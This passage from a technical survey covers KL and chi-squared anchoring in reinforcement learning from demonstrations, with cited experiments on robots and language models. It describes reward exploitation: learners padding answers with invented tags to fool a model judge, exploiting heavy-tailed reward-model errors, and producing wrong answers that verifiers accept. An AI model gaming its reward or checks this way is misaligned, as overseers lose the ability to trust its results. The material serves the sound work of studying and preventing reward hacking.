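Dropping the penalty can hurt in longer runs. *APO* (2025), which studied models that reason about images, found that training without the penalty was faster and better at first. Later, the unpenalized model's reasoning score declined while the penalized model's kept improving. The penalized model also did better on general tests throughout. *Scaling Up RL* keeps the penalty because it preserves variety in the answers and makes training more stable. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed at β = 0 when the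 reward came only at the end. However, those models were trained from scratch, and the penalty kept them close to the policy that had generated the latest data, so the result concerns stability more than demonstrations.

The clearest evidence on when to drop the penalty comes from Ackermann and colleagues, who trained small models on school mathematics. The reward was either a rule-based check of the answer or a score from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model acting as judge. The table gives real accuracy on test problems.

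| | Rule, 0.5B learner | Rule, 1.5B learner | Judge, 0.5B learner | Judge, 1.5B learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the penalty was useless or harmful. With the judge, the larger learner lost nearly all of its ability without a penalty, even though the judge was given the correct answer. Learners trained without the penalty filled their answers with brackets and invented tags that confused the judge. β was not tuned for these runs, so the reversal between the two rewards is more informative than the exact sizes of the gaps.

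### What to log, and which baselines to run

Standard training code already records the proxy reward and the KL, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats as core metrics. Engineers should also record β and the penalty as a share of the reward, and measure the true reward on held-out tasks at regular intervals. They should record the KL both per step and per attempt.

The size of the gradient is an extra signal that takes little compute to track. In the runs with a language-model judge, it rose as the learner began to exploit the judge. It won't rise for an exploit in a region where the reward is flat, so a steady gradient is only weak evidence that the learner isn't exploiting the judge.

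An average score can hide a decline on some problems. In another experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, an unregularized model kept improving on the easiest mathematics problems after step 250, from 87.0% to 87.9%, while its accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. Plotting a separate curve for each difficulty level, and for each part of a combined reward, makes such declines visible. When the anchor is weak, abilities outside the task also need to be tested. *Euston* (2026), which trains a model to stop agreeing with false mathematical claims, treats its measurement of general ability as essential because it used a β of only 0.001.

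People should also read samples, which can reveal problems that a plot of scores would not. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* shows an answer by another group's model that was full of English and Chinese, although a language detector scored it as almost certainly Thai.

The first baseline is the clone alone, measured on the same tasks as the learner. In the instruction-following experiments, a 0.5-billion-parameter model won 12.8% of comparisons both before reinforcement learning and after unpenalized training, so the training brought no improvement in win rate. The second baseline is reinforcement learning from the same starting point with β = 0, the same number of attempts and its own tuned learning rate. If it matches the anchored learner on true reward, the anchor isn't worth using.

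The third baseline removes the anchor late. Engineers take a checkpoint from the middle of the anchored run, continue one copy with the anchor and one without, and compare their true rewards. If the unanchored copy earns a higher true reward, the anchor had begun to limit performance. If its proxy reward rises while its true reward falls, the anchor was preventing an exploit and has to stay until someone fixes the reward. If the two copies perform equally well, the result is harder to interpret, because the unanchored copy may not have found the exploit yet. That copy should run for at least as many further attempts as the designers intend to train without the anchor.

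## Checking protection against the hazards of exploration

A learner that practices by trial and error faces three hazards. The reward may be so rare that random search never finds it. Some actions the learner tries may break things or hurt people. And a learner initialized by behavior cloning may lose the cloned skill when reward learning begins. Anchoring to demonstrations can help with each hazard, but success against one is no evidence of protection against the others, so engineers have to test protection against each one separately.

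### Rewards too rare to find by chance

Suppose a task needs 20 correct choices in a row, each from 4 actions, and gives a reward only at the end. A robot that acts at random succeeds on average once in $4^{20}$, or about $10^{12}$, attempts. At ten seconds per attempt, one success would take about 350,000 years. A clone that is right 95% of the time at each step succeeds in $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of its attempts, so it has successes to learn from within about a minute.

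Most of this benefit comes from starting as a clone, and the anchor helps to preserve it. If early updates lower the accuracy at each step from 95% to 80%, success over 20 steps falls from 36% to about 1%. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong actions, the KL divergence from the clone is 0.14 per step, or 2.8 per attempt, so a KL penalty discourages this drift even in attempts that earn no reward. But an anchor can't teach an action that the clone never learned. If the clone chooses the correct action at one of the steps only once in 1,000 visits, it succeeds about once in 2,650 attempts.

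Demonstrations can also guide exploration without an anchor. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019), in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, tested R2D3, a Q-learning program with memory, on eight tasks in a simulated 3D world. In one task, Baseball, the program has to find a stick, knock a ball off a high stand, pick up the ball and touch it to a sensor, which opens a door to the reward. The program sees only what is in front of it. Positions and colors change with every attempt, so replaying recorded movements doesn't work.

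Three people recorded 100 demonstrations of each task. R2D3 keeps these in a separate memory and draws each item in a training batch from that memory with a fixed probability. The paper describes the loss as ordinary Q-learning for both the demonstrations and the agent's own experience, with no imitation loss.

R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks and outperformed the average demonstrator on four. Behavior cloning, R2D3 without demonstrations, and R2D3 without memory learned none, although the two R2D3 variants trained for at least 10 billion steps per task. Gulcehre and colleagues label the version without memory DQfD but describe it as differing from R2D3 only in its network, so its failure is little evidence about DQfD's margin loss. For one of the two unsolved tasks, only 54% of the demonstrations had succeeded. After they added 30 more demonstrations, every run learned the task.

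Gulcehre and colleagues compared four shares of demonstrations in the training data on the six tasks that R2D3 could learn, with five runs for each combination of share and task. A share of 1/256 worked best on four tasks, and the share made little difference on the other two. Each batch held 32 sequences, so at that share the program replayed a demonstration about once every eight batches. The researchers suggest that larger shares may cause overfitting to the demonstrations.

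The demonstrations affected behavior long before any agent earned a reward. After 500 million steps of Baseball, no agent had earned a reward in 200 test attempts, but the agents trained with demonstrations were already picking up the stick and raising it, while those trained without them rarely touched it. By 4 billion steps, three of the five agents trained with demonstrations earned the reward on almost every attempt.

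This kind of guidance doesn't hold the learner to the demonstrated method. In a task that required stacking two blocks, R2D3 found a bug, which no demonstrator had used, that let it keep the door open by pressing a block against the sensor in a precise way.

### Replay and search without an anchor

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to robot control in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*. Their method, RLPD, trains from scratch, taking half of every batch from earlier recordings and half from data collected during training. It has no cloning phase, imitation loss or KL penalty.

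RLPD makes several updates per step of practice and trains an ensemble of critics, but its most important safeguard is *layer normalization*, which rescales the signals inside the critic. If $\psi$ is the rescaled output of the last hidden layer and $w$ holds the final weights, then in the paper's simplified analysis

$$|Q(s,a)| \le \|w\| \, \|\psi(s,a)\| \le \|w\|$$

The critic therefore can't give an unfamiliar action an arbitrarily high value. Unlike an anchor, this limit leaves the policy free to try the action, so that its actual value can be learned.

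Across 21 simulated tasks in three groups, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier method for each group. On the simulated-hand version of door opening, it scored 2.5 times the best published result. When Ball and colleagues gave it only the 22 human demonstrations from the simulated-hand data, it still beat earlier work, but without layer normalization it made no progress on any of those tasks. The main comparisons show that an anchor is often unnecessary, but they didn't include one with well-calibrated uncertainty, such as the Gaussian process of Rudner and colleagues, so we don't know whether such an anchor would have done better.

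Ball and colleagues describe their method as insensitive to the quality of the recordings. Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) disagree, arguing in *Advantage-Aligned Active Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* that sampling recorded steps uniformly makes learning highly sensitive to data quality. They instead favor steps that have a high estimated advantage and resemble what the learner currently does.

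Later programs did well on Atari's hardest games without demonstrations. In 2019, Go-Explore scored far above earlier programs on *Montezuma's Revenge* by saving promising states, returning to them and exploring from there. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual benchmark. Demonstrations therefore reduced the practice DQfD needed on these games, but its early lead doesn't prove that they were necessary.

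The Atari results don't carry over easily to robots. The original Go-Explore restored the game to a saved state, but nobody can restore a real arm and door exactly. Gulcehre and colleagues cite Arthur Juliani's critique that such methods rely on the game unfolding identically each time. On their own variable tasks, they also tried replacing demonstrations with two other exploration aids, and both failed on every task where they were tried.

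### Dangerous actions during practice

A KL penalty makes unusual actions rarer on average but doesn't rule out any particular one. Training subtracts the penalty only after a robot has acted, when its arm may already have hit a wall.

How little an average guarantees is easy to calculate. The KL divergence between whole attempts is always at least as large as the divergence for a single yes-or-no event, such as whether the arm hits the wall. If the clone hits the wall once in 1,000 attempts, this leaves room for the following rates:

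| Learner's divergence per attempt | Highest possible rate of hitting the wall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 2 | 39% |

A divergence of 0.5 is not unusual. The learner in the first section that lifted the lever half the time had about that much.

Rare states get even less protection. Suppose a person reaches past the arm in one attempt in 1,000, and the learner then always swings toward the hand, while the clone would do so only 1% of the time. The divergence in that state is 4.6, but it adds only 0.0046 to the average, too little to notice in a log. The clone may also wrongly give a high probability to a bad action there, in which case the penalty pulls the learner toward that action.

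Rana and colleagues warn that a KL penalty gives only limited safety guarantees during training. They compared the penalty with other ways of using a hand-written controller on two simulated tasks, driving around obstacles to a goal and reaching with an arm. In their own method, the controller mostly determines the action wherever the learner is uncertain. The middle columns show the improvement over the controller, and the last column shows results from a driving test with one fixed start and goal.

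| Method | Driving | Reaching | Collisions during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control weighted by certainty | 116% | 282% | None |
| Scheduled handover to the learner | 109% | 229% | Several |
| Learned correction added to the controller | 95% | 110% | Several |
| KL penalty toward the controller | 21% | Didn't learn | Fewer on average, but several |

The KL penalty reduced collisions but greatly lowered performance. The evidence comes from one simulated test, and the paper marks collisions on a map without giving totals. The safety also came from the controller, which its designers had scripted to be cautious. A simpler controller that headed straight for the goal still helped the robot learn, but it ran into obstacles, so Rana and colleagues consider it unsuitable for training real robots. A behavior-cloned policy has only the caution it learned from the recordings.

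Averaging the commands of a trusted policy and a learner is a simpler way to share control. *Dynamic Action Interpolation* (Cao, 2025) tested this on four simulated walking and running robots, with a clone as the trusted policy and the weight shifting steadily from the clone to the learner. After 250,000 steps, the humanoid robot earned an average reward of 1,861, compared with 349 without the clone, though results varied widely between runs. Cao didn't measure damage. The average of two safe commands can also be dangerous, for example when one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right.

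A hard limit is a check between the policy and the motors that blocks or replaces a forbidden command before the robot moves. If the check caps the gripper's force at 20 newtons, the robot can't press harder in any state, however high the expected reward, as long as the sensor and the check work. Hard limits only protect against hazards that engineers have foreseen and defined, so a force cap won't stop the arm from gently pushing a glass off a table.

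A person with a stop button can catch slow mistakes that the automatic limits miss. At ten actions per second, someone who takes half a second to react stops the robot five actions late. The automatic limits should therefore handle speed and force, while the person watches for slower mistakes. If the person also guides the arm back, the correction can serve as a demonstration, as in DAgger.

Engineers should log interventions as well as accidents, because an attentive supervisor can prevent every accident even when the policy is dangerous. They also need many attempts, because a robot that causes an accident in 1% of attempts still has a 5% chance of getting through 300 without one.

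### Losing the cloned skill

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, distinguish two kinds of the performance drop that AWAC was meant to prevent: *unlearning*, from which the learner may recover, and *forgetting*, which destroys the earlier training so badly that recovery is nearly impossible. When they removed the recordings at the start of practice on a simulated kitchen task, two standard methods fell to almost 0% success and never recovered. Cal-QL recovered but barely passed its starting level.

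They trace the collapse to critics that pretraining has made pessimistic about unfamiliar actions. Suppose the robot grips the lever at an angle that no recording contains. The next action is worth 0.8, but the critic rates it at 0.1. The training target for the previous step then falls to about 0.1, and the error spreads back through the attempt until the policy abandons movements that worked. Nair and colleagues had blamed the drop on unreliable values for unrecorded actions. In this account, the harm comes specifically from values that are too low.

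The remedy is warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL). Before any update, the robot runs the frozen pretrained policy for 5,000 steps and stores what happens. Training then continues with a fast version of soft actor-critic, using only the new data and no anchor. From the stored attempts, the critic can learn how much reward the policy's own actions bring. Performance still dips at first, but it recovers quickly. WSRL learned as fast as or faster than methods that kept all the recordings, and the 5,000 warm-up steps worked better than 5,000 steps from the old recordings.

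Zhou and colleagues also tried WSRL on a real arm that had to fit a pegged block into a frame. The pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up, it succeeded in all 20. They compared it with *SERL* (2024), a robot-learning package built on RLPD. SERL drew half of each batch from the same recordings. It had no successes after 50 minutes and often stalled in positions that the recordings didn't cover.

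A policy that fails one time in ten has a 12% chance of passing 20 trials in a row, so the perfect score is less certain than the gap between the methods. The recordings came from an earlier reinforcement learning run and varied in quality, which supports Liu and colleagues' complaint about RLPD. The experiment doesn't test how either method would perform with good human demonstrations.

WSRL is still partly constrained, because Cal-QL's pretraining discouraged unfamiliar actions. But continuing that pessimism during practice made learning much slower, even with the same warm-up. For a learner with a pretrained critic, a few thousand fresh steps may therefore provide the protection that engineers would otherwise seek from an anchor. A clone without a critic benefits less from this method, since Zhou and colleagues found that a pretrained critic sped up learning on some tasks.

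Forgetting doesn't always show up in ordinary training logs. In the kitchen runs, the critic's error on new attempts stayed small while its error on the old recordings grew sharply. Engineers should keep some recordings out of training and plot the critic's error and average value on them. They should also test the policy often early in practice, and return to the cloned policy if the success rate falls and doesn't recover.

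A rising KL divergence is a less reliable warning. Zhou and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from its pretrained version, separately for recorded states and states from practice. WSRL's policy stayed close to the pretrained version in the practice states and drifted more in the recorded ones, which may no longer have mattered. Plotting the divergence separately for each set of states helps to tell harmless drift from a lost skill.

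### When the anchor itself hinders exploration

Anchoring a learner to demonstrations makes the demonstrated path easy to find but can make a shortcut much harder to find. In the 20-step task, suppose that three unusual actions at the start open a shortcut. The clone takes each of them with probability 1/60, so it finds the shortcut once in 216,000 attempts on average, whereas choosing actions at random would find it once in 64. The learner gets no reward for the shortcut until it completes the whole sequence, but a KL penalty discourages each of the three actions from the first attempt onward.

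Rana and colleagues saw a similar effect on their maps of the driving task, where the robot with a KL penalty stayed close to the controller's route even though the program adjusted the penalty's strength automatically. Their own method could fail in the same way when they gave the controller too small a standard deviation. The controller then dominated the robot's actions, and the learner never improved because it had too little experience of what its own actions did. Standard deviations between 0.5 and 1 worked best. Above 1, the controller had too little influence to guide the robot, and learning failed again.

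When the anchor is too strong, the logs show a success rate stuck near the clone's, a KL divergence close to zero, and a policy variance that has shrunk to the reference's. The number of new states reached per thousand attempts also levels off early. A low divergence is no cause for concern while the success rate is still rising, because the learner may be perfecting the demonstrated method.

A stuck success rate can also mean that one step is too hard, so engineers should log intermediate stages as well as the final reward. Gulcehre and colleagues did this for Baseball and found that two of their five R2D3 runs were stuck at knocking the ball off its stand. If a robot reaches such a stage and then fails in nearly the same way every time, the anchor is a likely cause. Engineers can test this by continuing from that checkpoint with half the β, in a simulator or behind hard limits, and counting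 how often the robot gets past the stage.

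## Checking protection against reward exploitation

A learner can exploit a faulty reward while the training logs look normal. Whether an anchor prevents the exploitation depends on the flaw in the reward and on what kind of change the anchor penalizes.

### Comparing the learner with the reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines exploitation relative to the reference policy. It calls a proxy reward reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. A learner exploits the proxy if training on it leaves the learner with less true reward than the reference policy.

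One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence many human drivers. The designers want short commutes and use average speed as the reward. In normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the self-driving cars learn to maximize speed alone, they block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars on the ramps never arrive. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so their behavior doesn't show that the reward fails there.

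The definition sets a baseline, the reference's true reward, that engineers can measure before training starts. It is also lenient, because a learner that doubles the reference's true reward and then loses most of the gain doesn't count as exploiting the proxy until its true reward falls below the reference's.

### A lower bound on the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a learner's true reward must have improved if its proxy reward has risen enough and its behavior hasn't changed too much. They measure the change with the *occupancy measure* $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, which is the share of time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps discounted. The *chi-squared divergence* between the learner's occupancy measure and the reference's is

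$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[ \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)} - 1 \right]$$

Let $G_{\mathrm{proxy}}$ be the learner's gain over the reference in average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Let $G_{\mathrm{true}}$ be the same for the true reward, and let $r$ be the correlation between the two rewards. Then

$$G_{\mathrm{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left( G_{\mathrm{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2} \right)$$

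With the proxy and true reward both measured in standard deviations, the proof writes the proxy as $r$ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Moving from the reference's behavior to the learner's can raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

The bound suggests maximizing the average proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where

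$$\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and σ is 2, so λ is 1.2. A learner raises the average proxy reward by 2, which is one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 2, the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.6 × 1.41)/0.8 ≈ 0.19 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the bound is −0.25, and the learner may have become worse than the reference.

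The theorem requires the learner to avoid any state-action pair that the reference policy never visits. It also doesn't guarantee that a policy with a positive bound exists.

In practice, finding $r$ is harder. Designers have to measure the true reward on a sample of the reference's behavior, and that sample can miss a rare fault. The faulty hinge sensor from the section on anchor strength has a correlation of 0.83 with the true reward. With the matching λ, the chi-squared penalty leads to a true reward of 1.81, compared with 1.15 under the best KL penalty. But if the designers' sample contained no rattling, they would estimate $r$ as 1 and set λ to zero, and the learner would do nothing but rattle the sensor.

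### Penalizing where the learner ends up

The usual KL penalty compares the learner's action choices with the reference policy's in each state. Small differences in those choices can add up to a large difference in the states the learner reaches. Suppose a reference policy for dosing insulin varies each dose randomly, with a standard deviation of 5 units. The learner gives 1 unit less each time, perhaps because the reward penalizes the cost of insulin. The KL divergence is only 0.02 per dose. But if nothing corrects the shortfall, it reaches 100 units after 100 doses, twice the standard deviation of the reference's total.

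Laidlaw and colleagues show this pattern in a simulator of diabetes patients, where a policy that chose nearly the same actions as the reference policy produced glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the occupancy measure applies to the glucose levels themselves. They also prove that almost all penalties on action choices alone fail to give a general lower bound on the true reward.

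Choosing chi-squared over KL matters most for behavior that the reference rarely shows. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's probability to the reference's, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. The table shows both penalties for a learner that always does something the reference does only occasionally.

| How often the reference does it | KL | χ² | √χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
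| 1 in 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 9 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 999 | 32 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 999,999 | 1,000 |

An exploit that is a thousand times rarer than another adds only 6.9 to the KL penalty before multiplying by β, so a slightly larger false reward can offset this increase. Under the chi-squared penalty, the false reward has to be about 32 times larger.

Computing the occupancy measure directly is infeasible in large problems, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the reference's. They use its output to estimate the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and subtract a multiple of this estimate from the reward at each step. The penalty's accuracy therefore depends on the network's accuracy.

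### Tests on traffic, disease, insulin and text

The penalties were tested on the traffic and diabetes simulators, a pandemic simulator and a language model. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy reward leaves out the political damage some decisions cause. For the language model, the proxy was a small reward model and the true reward was a larger one. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for each penalty at its best strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

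| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy alone | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, action choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ², action choices | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| χ², states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |
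| KL, states visited | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – |
| χ², states visited | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Without a penalty, every learner ended far below its reference. Penalties on action choices prevented this in every simulator, but they did not really improve on the reference in the pandemic and glucose simulators. The KL penalty's apparent gain of 0.06 in the pandemic simulator is no larger than the variation between runs. Penalties on the states and actions visited improved on the reference in all three simulators.

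The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered less than whether the penalty applied to action choices or to occupancy. Chi-squared was usually slightly better, but KL did better in traffic and the pandemic simulator when only the states visited were penalized. The amount of protection was also a poor guide to how much improvement remained possible. The chi-squared penalty on states and actions achieved about 85% of the gain from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator.

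The language model has no separate occupancy results because its training treats each answer as one decision, which makes the two kinds of penalty identical. The penalties differ when a model acts over many turns or uses tools. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a language model on the "true" reward, which was a larger reward model, because they found that a learner could exploit it too. A second reward model is therefore a poor substitute for people in auditing a strongly optimized learner.

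Each penalty's strength in the comparison was also chosen after the fact, by picking the one that gave the highest true reward. A project can't do this if it can't measure the true reward. The occupancy penalties did work over a wider range of strengths, so a poor guess would do less harm.

### Planning for the worst reward that fits

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but consider every true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy. They train the learner to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Using the same units as before, they find that the worst case is exactly

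$$G_{\mathrm{true}} = r\,G_{\mathrm{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G_{\mathrm{proxy}}^2}$$

Subtracting the squared proxy gain accounts for the part of the change in behavior that produces that gain. If $r$ is 0.8, the proxy has gained one standard deviation, and $\chi^2 = 1$, the earlier bound guarantees a true gain of 0.5 and this one guarantees 0.8. Both bounds reach zero at $\chi^2 \approx 2.8$, so they guarantee improvement over the reference for exactly the same policies. Training with them can still produce different policies because they rank policies differently.

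The new objective also applies a much larger penalty when the proxy is weak. Relative to the proxy's standard deviation, the penalty's weight is $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$ instead of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. At a correlation of $r = 0.8$, the weight rises from 0.6 to 0.75, but at $r = 0.3$ it rises from 0.95 to 3.2.

Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than the earlier method in all their environments, along with higher average rewards and less variation over a wide range of correlations. The worst-case result is less surprising, since their method trains for it. They stress that accurate estimates of the occupancy measure are essential. In a second version, they assume the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and waiting time. Designers can then see from the worst-case weights which neglected feature could do the most harm.

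### When rare errors are enormous

Even if a proxy reward correlates well with the true reward on the reference policy's behavior, its error on a single rare attempt can still be large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the size of such rare errors can determine whether a KL penalty helps at all.

The proxy reward equals the true reward plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. If the error is heavy-tailed, a learner can raise its average proxy reward by very rarely producing an enormously overrated answer and behaving like the reference policy the rest of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference policy hardly changes.

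Suppose the reference produces an error above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, which is heavy-tailed. The learner raises that probability to $10/t$, which increases its average proxy reward by at least 10. The last column shows the KL from the same change if the tail is exponential ($e^{-t}$).

| Error above $t$ | How often the learner produces it | KL, heavy tail | χ², heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
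|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 100,000 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 10 million | 10 |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.00003 | 1 billion | 10 |

With the heavy tail, the learner keeps the full gain while the KL shrinks toward zero. Replacing the 10 with a larger number makes the gain as large as we like. At least 99% of the learner's answers follow the same distribution as before, so the true reward barely changes. A KL penalty on the occupancy measure has the same weakness. The chi-squared divergence grows in this example because these errors have finite variance, but the chi-squared penalty also fails when the tails are heavy enough to make the variance infinite.

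The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training with a fixed β would increase both the proxy reward and the KL, and possibly the true reward too. They are more pessimistic about holding the KL at a target, as the controllers in the section on anchor strength do. A learner that has reached the target can still raise the proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and they expect this to lower the true reward.

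If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty eventually raises the true reward as high as we like. This result depends on independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only on middling answers. Almost all of the very highest proxy scores then go to middling answers with large positive errors, so selecting for those scores stops improving the true reward.

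They also measured two open reward models. The scores from a model with 1.4 billion parameters looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, on 30,000 random strings of tokens. The scores from Starling 7B-alpha looked the same on 16,000 chatbot-written texts, but its scores on random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for texts whose Starling scores were too high. Producing the best text they found 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 and add 13.35 to the KL, so it would be a very poor exploit.

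These results are reassuring about two models, but a search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Light-tailed errors can also still allow exploitation if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which true performance began to fall once the KL from the initial model grew too large. They suspect that answers with unusually inflated scores tend to have features that people dislike. Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail, but it can introduce a new fault if extreme outcomes matter, as they do for a program that trades stocks.

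### A reward learned from people, then frozen

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined DQfD with a learned reward. The agent had no access to the game's score. It first imitated human demonstrations, and then an annotator compared pairs of 1.7-second clips. A reward model learned to predict the annotator's preferences, and DQfD maximized the model's output while keeping the margin loss on the demonstrations. In most experiments the annotator was a program that chose the clip with the higher game score, so the learned reward could be checked against the true one.

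With up to 6,800 comparisons per game, this beat pure imitation on at least seven of nine games. The annotator kept labeling new clips as the program improved. To test the reward model by itself, Ibarz and colleagues froze the best one for each game and trained a new program on it. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new program did much worse. Its predicted reward rose sharply while its game score collapsed.

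The paper mentions no change to the DQfD loss for these runs, so the demonstrations probably remained in memory with their margin loss. If so, an imitation loss did not prevent exploitation in the games where demonstrations had helped most with exploration. *Road Runner* may be another case, since the loss applies only to the recorded states.

Continuing to collect comparisons worked better. Once an exploit became common in the program's play, it appeared in the clips, the annotator marked it as worse, and the reward model learned to score it lower. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models, though the game score sometimes dropped temporarily during ordinary training, especially when the labels were noisy.

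Human annotators also introduced faults. They tended to prefer clips in which the program seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, so the reward model learned to give high rewards just for being in certain places. The program then got stuck there, repeating useless movements. New feedback therefore protects against exploits only if the people giving it judge the program's results rather than its apparent intentions.

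### Automatic checks that accept wrong answers

Many language models now train on rewards from a *verifier*, a program that accepts or rejects each answer. The reward is 0 or 1, so it has no heavy tail. But a verifier can accept a wrong answer, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out what a KL penalty guarantees in this case. If training starts at the reference, which passes the verifier with probability $p_0$, then under idealized training the KL never exceeds $(1-p_0)/\beta$. The policy's probability of giving a wrong answer that the verifier accepts can be higher or lower than the reference's, by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$.

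The limit is also loose at the strengths engineers use. Suppose the reference passes 60% of the time. Guaranteeing that accepted errors rise by at most 5 percentage points requires keeping the KL below 0.005, which takes β = 80. At that strength, the best anchored policy favors an accepted answer over a rejected one by only 1.3% more than the reference does, so it learns almost nothing.

The verifier gives every accepted answer the same reward, so the policy that maximizes the penalized objective multiplies the reference's probability of each accepted answer by the same factor. Suppose the reference answers a question correctly 40% of the time, gives a wrong but accepted answer 10% of the time, and fails the other 50%. One in five of its accepted answers is wrong. That share is the same under the optimal policy for every β, even as the policy's pass rate approaches 100%.

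Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, because changing a network's response to one question also changes its responses to others. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this effect in a network with about 100,000 parameters that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. The task is small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer. They made the verifier accept one wrong answer per question and varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer.

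When each wrong answer was accepted on only one question, training without a KL penalty reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong from about 13% to 2.5%. Each wrong answer was rejected on the other 63 questions, and learning to avoid it there made the network less likely to give it anywhere. With β = 0.3, the KL penalty preserved the reference's mistakes, so the share stayed at about 13% and accuracy after training was 0.821, compared with 0.978 without the penalty.

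When all 64 questions accepted the same wrong answer, none of them trained the model against it, so the outcome depended on the training method and step size. At the standard setting, the average share of wrong answers changed little, while with GRPO it rose by 66 percentage points. A penalty that preserves the reference's mixture of answers would be valuable in such a case. Li and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty helps only if the reference's mixture is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

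The network is tiny, and the researchers deliberately introduced the errors in its initial training. But chatbots also start from imperfect demonstrations, and a penalty for moving away from a model trained to imitate them can preserve that model's mistakes as well as its skills.

### Why the training record isn't enough

More detailed training logs won't reveal wrong answers that the verifier accepted. Moya and colleagues imagine two worlds with the same verifier. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training makes the same updates and leaves the same record of answers, rewards, gradients and KL. No program that reads only that record can distinguish the two worlds. Somebody has to add information about correctness, either by checking answers or by using knowledge of the task that isn't built into the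 verifier.

Researchers tested such checks on a half-billion-parameter language model that had to replace digits according to rules. The verifier looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

Their remedy uses labels from audits to make known errors less likely. It removes the part of each correction that would slow the rise in accepted answers, so probability moves from wrong accepted answers to correct ones. After training, 97.2% of accepted answers were correct when all of them were audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter were. Those audits were always right and the exploit was easy to recognize, so accuracy would probably be lower in a real project.

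The kind of errors an audit finds can matter more than the number. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to their verifier that removed the same number of wrong answers it had been accepting. One repair rejected a wrong answer common to all the questions, and the other rejected errors specific to single questions. Accuracy after training was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second, and the gap grew to 38 points at a larger step size. The verifier's reward stayed above 97% in every case.

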